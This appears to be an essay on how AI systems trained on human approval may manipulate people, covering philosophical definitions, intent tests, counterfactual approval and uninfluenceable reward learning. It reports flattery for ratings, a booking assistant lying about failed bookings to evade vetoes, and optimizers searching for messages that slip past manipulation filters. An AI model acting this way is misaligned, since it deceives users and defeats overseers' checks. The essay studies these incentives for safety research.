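A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking would be the clearest example of bypassing reason, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. But hardly any everyday manipulation is like this. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore proposed a broader version in 2019, which defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not, and could not easily become, aware of. A teenager who nags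 a parent for a new phone is a counterexample, since the parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why.

A still broader version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. This covers nagging, but also graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and dressing up for a date, which is little evidence of how a person looks on other days. A defender could reply that reason includes appropriate emotions, so a frightening picture of a real danger is a rational appeal. As Noggle points out, the defender then has to say which emotional appeals are appropriate, which is close to the original question of which influences are manipulative.

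On the trickery account, manipulation gives people faulty mental states, including false beliefs, inappropriate emotions and misplaced attention. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago gives Othello false beliefs, but also unwarranted suspicion and excessive jealousy. Attention is misplaced when a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Nagging is again a counterexample, as are peer pressure and charm, because people can give in to them without getting any facts wrong or feeling anything inappropriate.

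Philosophers who hold this view also disagree about whose standard makes a mental state faulty. Suppose someone sincerely believes a useless diet cures cancer and frightens a friend into trying it. This may be manipulation if the standard is the truth, but not if it is the influencer's own standard. Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to establish, its designer would probably have to choose the truth-based standard and specify what it requires. That is feasible for facts about cancer, but much less so for how guilty a person should feel about not calling their mother.

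On the pressure account, manipulation falls between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which leaves no reasonable alternative. This fits nagging and emotional blackmail. An early example from medical ethics is a patient who takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. But a conjuror's misdirection or a lie can manipulate someone without pressure, so most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among several.

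Joining the accounts with an "or" covers more cases but doesn't explain what those cases have in common. Noggle proposed in 2025 that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure leads people to act against their own better judgment. This account is more unified, but it needs a standard for what counts as a mistake, and critics doubt that pressure always works this way. For example, a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have correctly judged that the peace was worth it.

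A designer who chooses a neutral definition of manipulation to avoid these disputes would still have to decide which manipulation is bad before discarding manipulated approval. Some psychologists use "manipulation" as little more than a synonym for influence, and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts many harmless kindnesses as manipulation, such as putting an insecure person at ease. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence would pick out the right cases, but the designer would already have to know which influence is wrongful to apply the definition.

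### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

AI researchers have looked for definitions of manipulation that would let them measure it. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 definition has four components: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it is harmful.

An incentive to manipulate is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, because a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, and a system with the incentive may never act on it. Some researchers have suggested the cautious rule of treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this rule would condemn a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises to help students learn more. The program's purpose is to change what students believe, and a student may have asked for that.

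Covertness is hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed a system's influence, but people may be wrong about how the system works, and the question may prompt them to say yes. An indirect measure is how well people understand the system, such as whether they can predict what it will do. A designer also has to decide what people need to know, since they may be unaware of how the system makes decisions, how its developer trained it, or that they are dealing with a system at all.

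Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it and don't agree. A nagged parent fits neither category. The parent knows about the influence and doesn't welcome it, but can still refuse, whereas their paper defines coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option.

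AI researchers still often define manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition fits a shopping assistant secretly instructed to promote one brand. It fits a flattering chatbot less well, because it is public knowledge that developers train chatbots on user ratings, and many users can tell when they are being flattered. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously argues that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but that relying on it sometimes backfires.

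Harm requires the most judgment. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. To apply this to a change in someone's political opinions, a designer would have to decide which opinions leave that person better off. A company could instead ask its users, for example, how much time they want to spend on its platform next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. This replaces some of the designer's judgment with the users' own. But the company may profit from ignoring the first answer, and its system may have influenced the second. People may also state preferences about themselves that a company ought not to serve.

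### A causal test for intent

Intent is the component of manipulation that researchers have defined most precisely. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed. For example, someone who waters a plant to make it grow would not bother if the plant were certain to grow without water.

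In simplified form, an agent that follows policy π intends outcome o if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{O=o}\right]$$

U is the agent's utility, and the subscript O = o means that the outcome happens whatever the agent does. The full definition also excludes side effects by requiring that no smaller set of guaranteed outcomes would be enough. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, and destroys a neighbour's car in the process, intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

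Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a recommender that scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. Always showing addictive content scores 1, while always showing comedy scores 0.5 on average. If the user were certain to watch whatever was shown, always showing comedy would also score 1, so, under the definition, a recommender that shows addictive content intends the user to watch.

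But a recommender that finds out what users want and shows it to them also scores 1, and by the same calculation it intends the user to watch. The test correctly identifies both recommenders' goal but does not distinguish the helpful one from the manipulative one. To tell them apart, a designer has to specify that addictive content is an unacceptable way of getting someone to watch.

A researcher can apply the definition by changing a situation and watching what the system does, without inspecting its internal workings. Ward and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. A developer could also test for flattery by telling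 a chatbot that the user will give it five stars whatever it writes. If the flattery stopped, the developer would have some evidence that the chatbot had been flattering the user for the rating.

Another test shows how such evidence can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have led it to put more weight on avoiding harm and less on being helpful. The flattery test has the same weakness, since mentioning ratings might simply remind a chatbot to be honest.

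Intent also matters for identifying deception, which Carroll and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation. On the usual definition, deceivers intend someone to believe something they themselves think is false. Even though every crash story is true, the man telling them may be deceiving his friend if he knows that flying is safe and wants her to think otherwise. If he is terrified of flying himself, he is not deceiving her. A test for intent can help establish what a system is trying to make people believe, but not what the system itself believes.

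Some philosophers doubt that manipulation requires much intent. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone just by aiming to get them to do something while being reckless about the means. Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps those that increase engagement. It could end up with a design that would count as manipulative if a person had chosen it deliberately. Michael Klenk's account would cover this case, because it defines manipulation by a disregard for whether the influence gives people good reasons. That account seems to fit systems trained on approval better, because their training rewards replies that raise the rating regardless of how they do it.

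### What the accounts imply for the four cases

| Case | Is the influence hidden? | Does it produce a faulty mental state? | Is there pressure? | Is the change intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | No | Only if loving jazz is a mistake | A little, if the pupil wants to please | Yes |
| Therapist | Yes | No, if the therapist is right about Charlie | No | Yes |
| Doctor | Yes | Depends on how afraid the patient should be | No | Yes |
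| Crash stories | Partly, since the friend doesn't hear about safe flights | Yes, if flying is safe | No | Yes |

The two most measurable tests, intent and hidden influence, match ordinary opinion poorly. Intent is present in every case, so it can't separate manipulation from legitimate influence. The hidden influence test puts the therapist in the same category as the doctor, and the therapist fits that category more clearly than the man with the crash stories does. The test based on faulty mental states comes closest to what most people would say, but nearly every answer in its column depends on what the person ought to believe, feel or enjoy.

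The doctor's case is the most relevant to chatbots, because the doctor can't avoid influencing the patient. Giving both figures doesn't help much, since one has to come first. Defenders of deliberate framing conclude from this that it isn't manipulative. Noggle replies with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

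A chatbot likewise has to choose some wording and order for its answer, and training on approval will favour whichever framing people approve of most. A designer could have it choose at random between equally accurate framings. This would remove the incentive, but it would also stop the chatbot from choosing the framing that patients understand best.

### One structure, two verdicts

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues argue that a mathematical model of the whole situation is not enough to work out the right behaviour, so a designer cannot use one to avoid defining manipulation. Their argument uses the cases of Bob's conspiracy content and Diana's exercise, which have the same mathematical structure. Suppose the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. If it starts at random in one of the two situations, any rule that chooses its behaviour from the model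 alone will be wrong in at least one of them, however the rule combines the preferences of earlier and later selves.

The argument depends on judging the two cases differently, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging Diana may be paternalistic. Someone who thinks the trainer should respect her wish to stay on the couch can judge both cases the same way. But some pair of cases very likely does call for different judgments, since people welcome some changes they first resisted and regret others.

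A more serious objection is that the models are incomplete, because they record that an action changes a person's outlook but not how. A designer could add a variable for whether the person ends up with false beliefs, and the two models would then differ. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result relies partly on missing information, but doubt that designers could identify and collect everything relevant in practice. The result therefore leaves room for a formal definition of manipulation, but the definition has to include the morally relevant facts, and someone has to decide which facts those are.

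Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that tries to do without that decision. A system may follow a policy π only if every outlook the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of the policy π as judged from outlook θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy has a higher expected score from one outlook without having a lower one from another. The rule allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome, and it doesn't require comparing one self's scores with another's.

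Its main weakness is that it is too cautious. For both Bob and Diana, the only policy that passes is to do nothing, because the original Bob and the tired Diana each object to any influence. The rule also gives a veto to selves who would exist only if the system created them. Suppose Bob would welcome a lesson on checking sources, but the recommender could turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would hate it. The rule then forbids the system from offering the lesson. Leaving that self out of Θ would solve the problem, but it would require deciding that his outlook is illegitimate.

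### How a change in values comes about

Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that people's values are malleable. If so, a designer can't protect people simply by keeping their values fixed. Ammann asks how a change in values came about rather than whether the new values are better. This avoids having to judge the result by either the old values or the new ones, which may give opposite answers.

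The argument rests on two examples. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and goes to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love the music. Both end up with the same taste, so the merits of jazz can't explain why Elsa's case is worse. For Ammann, the main difference is that Daniel directed the change himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point.

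Legitimacy in this sense can come in degrees. Finley comes to love jazz because a recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about it. Finley didn't go looking for a new interest, and the recommender may have weakened Finley's ability to reflect and stop, but much less than the cult weakened Elsa's. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

Judging the methods of influence is better than judging its outcomes, because people who disagree about which values are good can often agree that a cult's methods are bad. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. A ban on influence would miss the second harm. For example, a therapy chatbot that keeps Charlie from questioning his unhealthy patterns of thought would prevent legitimate change,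 even if his values stayed the same.

The therapist passes the test, as long as Charlie chose therapy and can leave. The teacher is a harder case, because the pupil didn't choose the class and can't walk out, yet few people would call a music lesson illegitimate. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and names education and parenting as areas that could test it. The doctor and the man with the crash stories mostly fall outside it, because they change a decision or a belief about risk, not what someone values.

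Being able to stop is also not enough if the influence has removed the wish to stop. A year after joining, Elsa may be free to leave the cult but have no desire to. A system that made people content with its influence could offer them a way out at every step without anyone taking it. To rule this out, a designer would have to establish that people could still come to want to leave, which is much harder to observe than whether they are free to leave.

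The test can also reject changes that people would be glad of. Ammann accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out, and thinks avoiding much worse outcomes justifies this. One reader objected that some good changes, like crossing a hanging bridge, can't safely be stopped halfway. A designer who allowed exceptions for such changes would again have to judge which outcomes justify them.

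### Whether a partial definition is enough

Several philosophers think it is a mistake to search for a complete definition of manipulation. Cohen argues that manipulation has no strict boundary, only clear cases that others resemble to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it matters more to identify the feature that makes an influence seem manipulative, and to ask whether that feature is objectionable, than to define manipulation completely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms that governments should regulate.

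A designer could follow this advice by forbidding lies, threats and the exploitation of known addictions, and leaving the doctor's case unresolved. Even this short list requires value judgments, but most people share them. The list should also work reasonably well against manipulation that a language model has merely copied from its training text. A filter that recognises 95% of manipulative messages will remove about 95% of them if the model does not adapt its messages to evade it.

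The result is different if the system searches for messages that score well. Suppose it drafts 100 manipulative messages for one user, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 - 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Even if the filter caught 99% of such messages, at least one would get through 63% of the time. In practice the filter's mistakes would not be independent, because it would tend to miss the same kinds of message. That may delay the first success, but once the system finds a kind the filter misses, training can reinforce its use with every user. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did something similar when vetoes stopped it from lying about failed bookings.

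Sunstein's proposal is for a legal system, which has defences that an automatic filter lacks. A court can recognise a new trick as a violation of the law's purpose, even if the law doesn't mention it, and the prospect of punishment may deter people from looking for loopholes. An AI system in training, by contrast, receives its reward as soon as a message passes the filter.

How much a gap matters depends on what a system can achieve through it. Suppose a designer forbids every false statement, and there are 20 facts about a proposal, ten for it and ten against. Each favourable fact doubles a reasonable person's odds that the proposal is good, and each unfavourable one halves them. Someone who started at even odds and heard all 20 would still be at even odds. If the system mentions only three facts, all favourable, and the person assumes it chose them fairly, the odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability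 of about 89%. The designer could require equal numbers of facts on each side, but if facts differ in strength, the system could then pair the strongest ones in favour with the weakest ones against.

A partial definition can therefore be good enough if the influence it misses is weak, or if the system would lose more than it gains by using that influence. Designers could keep the influence weak by limiting how much a system may change people's minds by any method, but this would restrict teaching as well as fraud. They could also use the definition only to audit a finished system, and keep it out of the training reward so that training doesn't select for ways around it. This protection weakens if they discard every version that fails the audit and keep training until one passes, because they are then selecting for systems that pass, whether or not those systems manipulate people.

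## Counterfactual approval and approval treated as evidence

A designer who can't define manipulation well enough to filter it out can try to make it useless to the system. One way is to score the system on *counterfactual approval*, the approval people would have given had the system followed a fixed baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If the system changes a user's mind, the changed opinion doesn't count. Another way is to reward the system for giving people what they want, and treat their approval only as evidence of what that is. Approval won by flattery is then poor evidence, which makes the system worse at giving people what they want.

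### Scoring by an uninfluenced standard

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) explain counterfactual scoring using the example of an envelope. If an agent has to maximize whatever reward function someone puts in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own and put that in. Suppose the agent instead has to maximize the reward function that the person would have written if nobody had switched it on. It can still forge a note, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the person would have written.

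Everitt and colleagues worked this out as a design for learning agents. At time t the agent receives

$$R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t)$$

where S_t is the actual state of the world, and Θ̃_t is the reward function that the user's corrections would have produced by then if the agent had followed a safe baseline policy. Their causal diagram, called a twin network, contains most of the variables twice. In one copy the agent's own actions lead to the actual states, and in the other the safe policy's actions lead to hypothetical ones. The score combines actual states with the hypothetical reward function. Since no arrow runs from the agent's actions into the hypothetical copy, the agent can't raise its score by tampering with the user.

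Suppose the safe policy in the grid world with rocks and diamonds is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have told it to gather diamonds, so it gathers them without meeting the user first.

A recommender with inaction as its baseline would score each conspiracy video at -100 for Bob, however much he has come to enjoy them. Scoring by Bob's initial preferences gives the same result, but the two methods differ when people would have changed on their own. If Charlie would have come to question his unhealthy patterns of thought without his therapy chatbot, counterfactual approval reflects that change instead of locking in the old patterns.

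Nobody can observe what Bob would have thought if he had never used the recommender, so the system has to predict it. Everitt and colleagues think an agent can learn to do this if the causes of people's judgments work the same way with and without the agent. A company could also withhold its recommendations from a random group of users and collect their opinions. That would show how the recommender changes opinions on average, but not what Bob would have thought.

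### An oracle whose answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make the hypothetical case real from time to time. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Theirs writes an answer, and a random event occasionally erases it before anyone can read it. After an erasure, an automated system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. A suitable reward is

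$$R = -\,I_E\,(F - o)^2$$

where F is the quantity the oracle has to predict, o is its answer, and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can affect its score only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is what it expects F to be in that case.

In a small experiment, an oracle predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose investors reacted to published predictions. A company's profit after publication was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If the oracle predicts 6 for a company that would have made 6, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because the company would then make 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if its predictions weren't published, but its predictions remained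 wrong when they were published.

That inaccuracy is often what people need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope to prevent them, so a useful warning should turn out false. It also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design needs an automated scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate. It also requires that people not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

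The method is harder to use for approval, because a person can't approve of advice they haven't read. An oracle could predict how happy a user will be with their job next year if nobody advises them, but that prediction doesn't show which advice to give. To score advice, a designer has to judge what happens after it by the standards the user would have had without it, even though the unadvised user who holds those standards never sees the result.

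### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues studied when an agent can steer the process by which it learns its goal. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier.

| What the child knows | Type of learning | What happens when the child asks |
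|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not which career they favour | Uninfluenceable | The child discovers a fact that was already settled |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The choice of parent may change the goal, but the child can't tell in which direction |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child picks its own goal by picking a parent |

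Learning is *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it expects to learn on average. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and P(R | h) the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function R after that history. The average

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

must then be the same for every policy π, and must remain so from any later point onward.

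Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the environment μ settles the reward function and the agent's history serves only as evidence about μ:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The converse holds on average if the set of possible environments is large enough, but without that condition an unriggable process can still give an agent a strong incentive to manipulate its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and makes it want that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to want the other side to win instead. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by switching, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning it.

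Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every goal it might learn. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career it ends up with. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 - 1 = 9 points as a banker, which is more than the 1 point it would get as a doctor. A child already set on either career would have preferred not to lose the point.

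Armstrong and colleagues also ran the example as a grid world, in which the agent could collect money or a stethoscope and lost 0.1 points with each step. When both parents would have said doctor, the ordinary learner avoided asking them. Until it asked, it weighted the two careers equally, so going straight to the money was worth 0.5 × 10 - 0.1 = 4.9 points. Asking would have left it with less than 1 point.

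The counterfactual agent used the answer it would have received under a default policy of walking to the mother. It predicted that she would say "doctor" and went directly to the stethoscope, earning 0.9 points. Judged by her answer, the ordinary learner's trip to the money was worth -0.1.

Her standard was correct in this experiment only because the researchers chose a default policy that visits her. If the default policy had visited the father, his standard would have been correct. The designer of a medical chatbot faces the same choice, because the user might otherwise have asked a doctor, a friend or a search engine, and each would have left the user with different opinions. Uninfluenceable learning prevents the chatbot from choosing among these sources, so the designer has to choose.

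### Removing only some of the incentives

A designer may want a system to influence some things and not others. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as political beliefs may be. The agent evaluates each action as though the delicate part would develop as it does under a default action ā. In simplified form, it chooses

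$$\arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,\right]$$

where Z_ā is the delicate part as it would be after the default action.

In their example, a robot is fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point and the short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary agent would push the person and take the short way. A robot that treats the person's position as delicate calculates as though the person will stay on the path, which makes the short way worth nothing, so it takes the long way. If the person has already fallen in by accident, this robot takes the short way and has no incentive to pull them out. A chatbot that treats its user's beliefs as delicate would likewise gain nothing by correcting a false one.

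Counterfactual reward functions and decoupled approval are both special cases of this method that use different defaults. The ideal default is what would have happened under a trustworthy policy. If that is too hard to simulate, Farquhar and colleagues suggest predicting how the delicate part usually changes, or assuming it doesn't change. For effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure the quantity the agent should maximize, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

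The researchers tried all three defaults in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought it wrong to try to reshape tastes but fine to earn loyalty through good service. Tastes changed more slowly than with an ordinary recommender, and the recommendations were about as accurate. Tastes still changed because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat.

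Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. They know of no general way to prove stability. For example, if the videos Bob finds most interesting also radicalize him, a recommender will change his views even if it has no incentive to.

### Approval as evidence of what people want

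A system can use what people actually say as evidence of what they want, instead of asking what an uninfluenced person would have said. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the best-known model of this, a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ representing what the person wants. The person knows θ, and the robot has to infer it from the person's behaviour. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

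People in this game have a reason to teach the robot their preferences. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 points to someone and a staple 0.51. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person makes two staples, the robot may conclude that they strongly prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9 points. If the person makes one of each and the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. The person gives up 0.02 points at first to gain 4.1 later. The robot interprets the person's choice correctly only if it knows that the person is teaching.

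Everitt and colleagues classify this as direct learning of the intended reward function. Under assumptions similar to those they needed for planning with the current reward function, the agent's only incentive concerning users' feedback is to make it more informative. Flattery then loses its value. Suppose a user is equally likely to want an easy job or a hard one. The easy job is worth 10 points if the user wants it, the hard job is worth 1 if they want that, and the wrong job is worth nothing. The user tells the truth if asked honestly, but if flattered, names the easy job 95% of the time, whichever job they want.

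| What the assistant does | Points it expects | Points the user gets on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asks honestly | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Flatters, and treats the answer as uninformative | 5 | 5 |
| Flatters, and treats every answer as truthful | 9.55 | 4.775 |

An assistant that understands the effect of flattery learns nothing from the flattered answer. It therefore does the easy job, which is the better guess, and expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, half a point less than it would expect without flattering. An assistant that takes every answer at face value expects 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55 points from flattering, so it has a strong incentive to flatter.

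That incentive arises when the assistant learns from experience how flattered users answer but keeps a fixed rule for interpreting their answers. If it consistently believed that users always tell the truth, it would expect half of them to name the hard job however it asked. It would then have no reason either to flatter them or to avoid flattering them, and it would believe whatever they said.

The assistant can't correct its rule of interpretation by collecting more data, because it never observes what users really want. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the designer has to supply the rule. A common rule assumes that people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it, using the same formula that reward models apply to comparisons. That rule doesn't describe a user whom the system has deceived. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement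 Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) relaxed the assumption that the person is rational and made much larger games solvable, but the designer still has to specify how people choose.

In the 2026 study of Claude conversations, a good rule would have had to discount the high ratings from users who had adopted a false belief, since they probably didn't know that anything was wrong.

### Behaviour cannot separate preferences from mistakes

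It might seem that a sufficiently capable system could work out for itself how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't do so from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions. Together these produce the person's policy:

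$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only π, and for any reward function, some planner produces the same behaviour. If Bob watches conspiracy videos every evening, he may be rational and enjoy them. He may also hate them and be perfectly bad at getting what he wants, or have no preferences and just be disposed to watch them. These accounts can all predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so further observation won't show which is correct.

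Scientists usually handle this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The absurd accounts are very simple by this measure. An account in which Bob values doing exactly what he does needs little more than a description of his behaviour. Reversing both a person's preferences and their competence adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so simplicity barely distinguishes a sensible account from its opposite.

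A realistic account also has to describe hundreds of biases and how strong each one is. The researchers therefore think it is more complex than the absurd accounts, though they argue for this only informally. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and a system needs some of them before it can interpret approval. For example, it might assume that what Bob says on a calm morning counts for more than what he clicks on at midnight. Looking inside a person's reasoning could provide more evidence, but the observer would have to know what each part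 means.

A system with a mostly correct view of someone's preferences may still have reason to override them. Suppose an assistant could give its user new preferences that are very easy to satisfy, and thinks there is a 5% chance that these would count as what the user really wants. Satisfying them would be worth 200 points if they did count. If they didn't, the result would be worth 5 points by the user's original preferences, compared with 10 for leaving the user alone. Overriding then has an expected value of

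$$0.05 \times 200 + 0.95 \times 5 = 14.75$$

so the assistant overrides. Since it can choose which preferences to create, it can look for ones with a large enough payoff. To prevent this, the designer could give such preferences no weight at all, or limit how much they can count compared with the original ones. Either choice is a judgment about which versions of a person have authority.

### Old standards, good advice and the demand for information

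Counterfactual approval goes out of date as a person's life changes. Suppose an assistant teaches a user to cook, and two years later the user loves elaborate recipes. Without the assistant, the user would still prefer ready meals, so the assistant scores higher by ordering them. A designer could keep the baseline current by updating it every month to match the person's preferences at that time, but each update would also include any changes the system has caused since the last one, even harmful ones.

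The actual user may object to the ready meals and be ignored. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. A system that treats feedback as evidence may also ignore a correction if its model wrongly classifies it as uninformative. They suggest letting users replace the learning process itself, and designing the agent to plan as though nobody will, so that it has no incentive to prevent the replacement. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can freely modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

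Scoring a chatbot by what a user would have thought without it can also remove its incentive to give good advice. Suppose a patient refuses a useful scan because he wrongly believes that it will poison him. An explanation would change his mind, but it would not raise the chatbot's score. The designer could instead use a baseline policy that states the relevant facts, so that the score depends on the informed patient's judgment. Someone would then have to decide which facts are relevant and how to present them, and defining manipulation requires the same decisions.

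A system that treats the refusal as evidence can do better, since it may infer that the patient wants to stay healthy and would welcome the explanation. It may also decide that he really wants the scan and arrange one despite his refusal. His behaviour can't show whether he has made a mistake or has an unusual preference about his own body. A designer who wants his refusal to be final has to make the system obey it as well as treat it as evidence.

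Both methods can also make a system intrusive. Everitt and colleagues showed that neither removes the incentive to obtain more information, and give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. In the example of the two jobs, an honest answer raised the expected value from 5 to 5.5, so the assistant would give up almost half a point to get one. If both jobs mattered a thousand times as much, it would give up almost 500 points. The user's dislike of interrogation may count against interrogating them, but enough useful information can outweigh it. A designer who thinks people are entitled to keep some things private has to add this as a separate rule.

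### The would-be poet and three uses of a baseline

Counterfactual approval can reward an assistant for turning a person into something he would hate being, even if the system predicts him perfectly and nobody tampers with the standard. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. If his assistant does nothing, he never takes up writing and keeps longing to. The uninfluenced Derek therefore approves of every step towards becoming a poet, so an assistant scored by his judgment will make him a poet and keep him writing even though he hates it.

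Carroll and colleagues compare three objectives that use inaction as a baseline. The *natural shifts* objective is a form of counterfactual approval. It scores each step by the outlooks a person might have had at that time without the system, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

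This objective can reward clickbait as well as Derek's misery. A user who has never seen clickbait still trusts the recommender and would score clickbait highly, so the system may keep showing it long after the actual user has become disillusioned.

The *constrained real-time reward* objective goes back to scoring each step by the person's actual outlook at the time. It allows only policies under which that outlook develops exactly as it would have without the system:

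$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This constraint protects Derek because it forbids his assistant from motivating him. But a person's outlook includes their beliefs and emotions, so an assistant also breaks the constraint by answering a question or cheering someone up. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the constraint allows only inaction. A designer could allow small changes, but would have to decide how to measure them and how large they can be.

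The remaining objective is the rule that a policy must be at least as good as inaction from every outlook the person could come to have, which gives the original Bob and the tired Diana a veto. Applied to the recurring examples, the three objectives give these results:

| Objective | Bob, before any conversion | Diana, tired on the couch | Derek, before he writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Leave her on the couch | Make him a poet |
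| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave her on the couch | Leave him alone |
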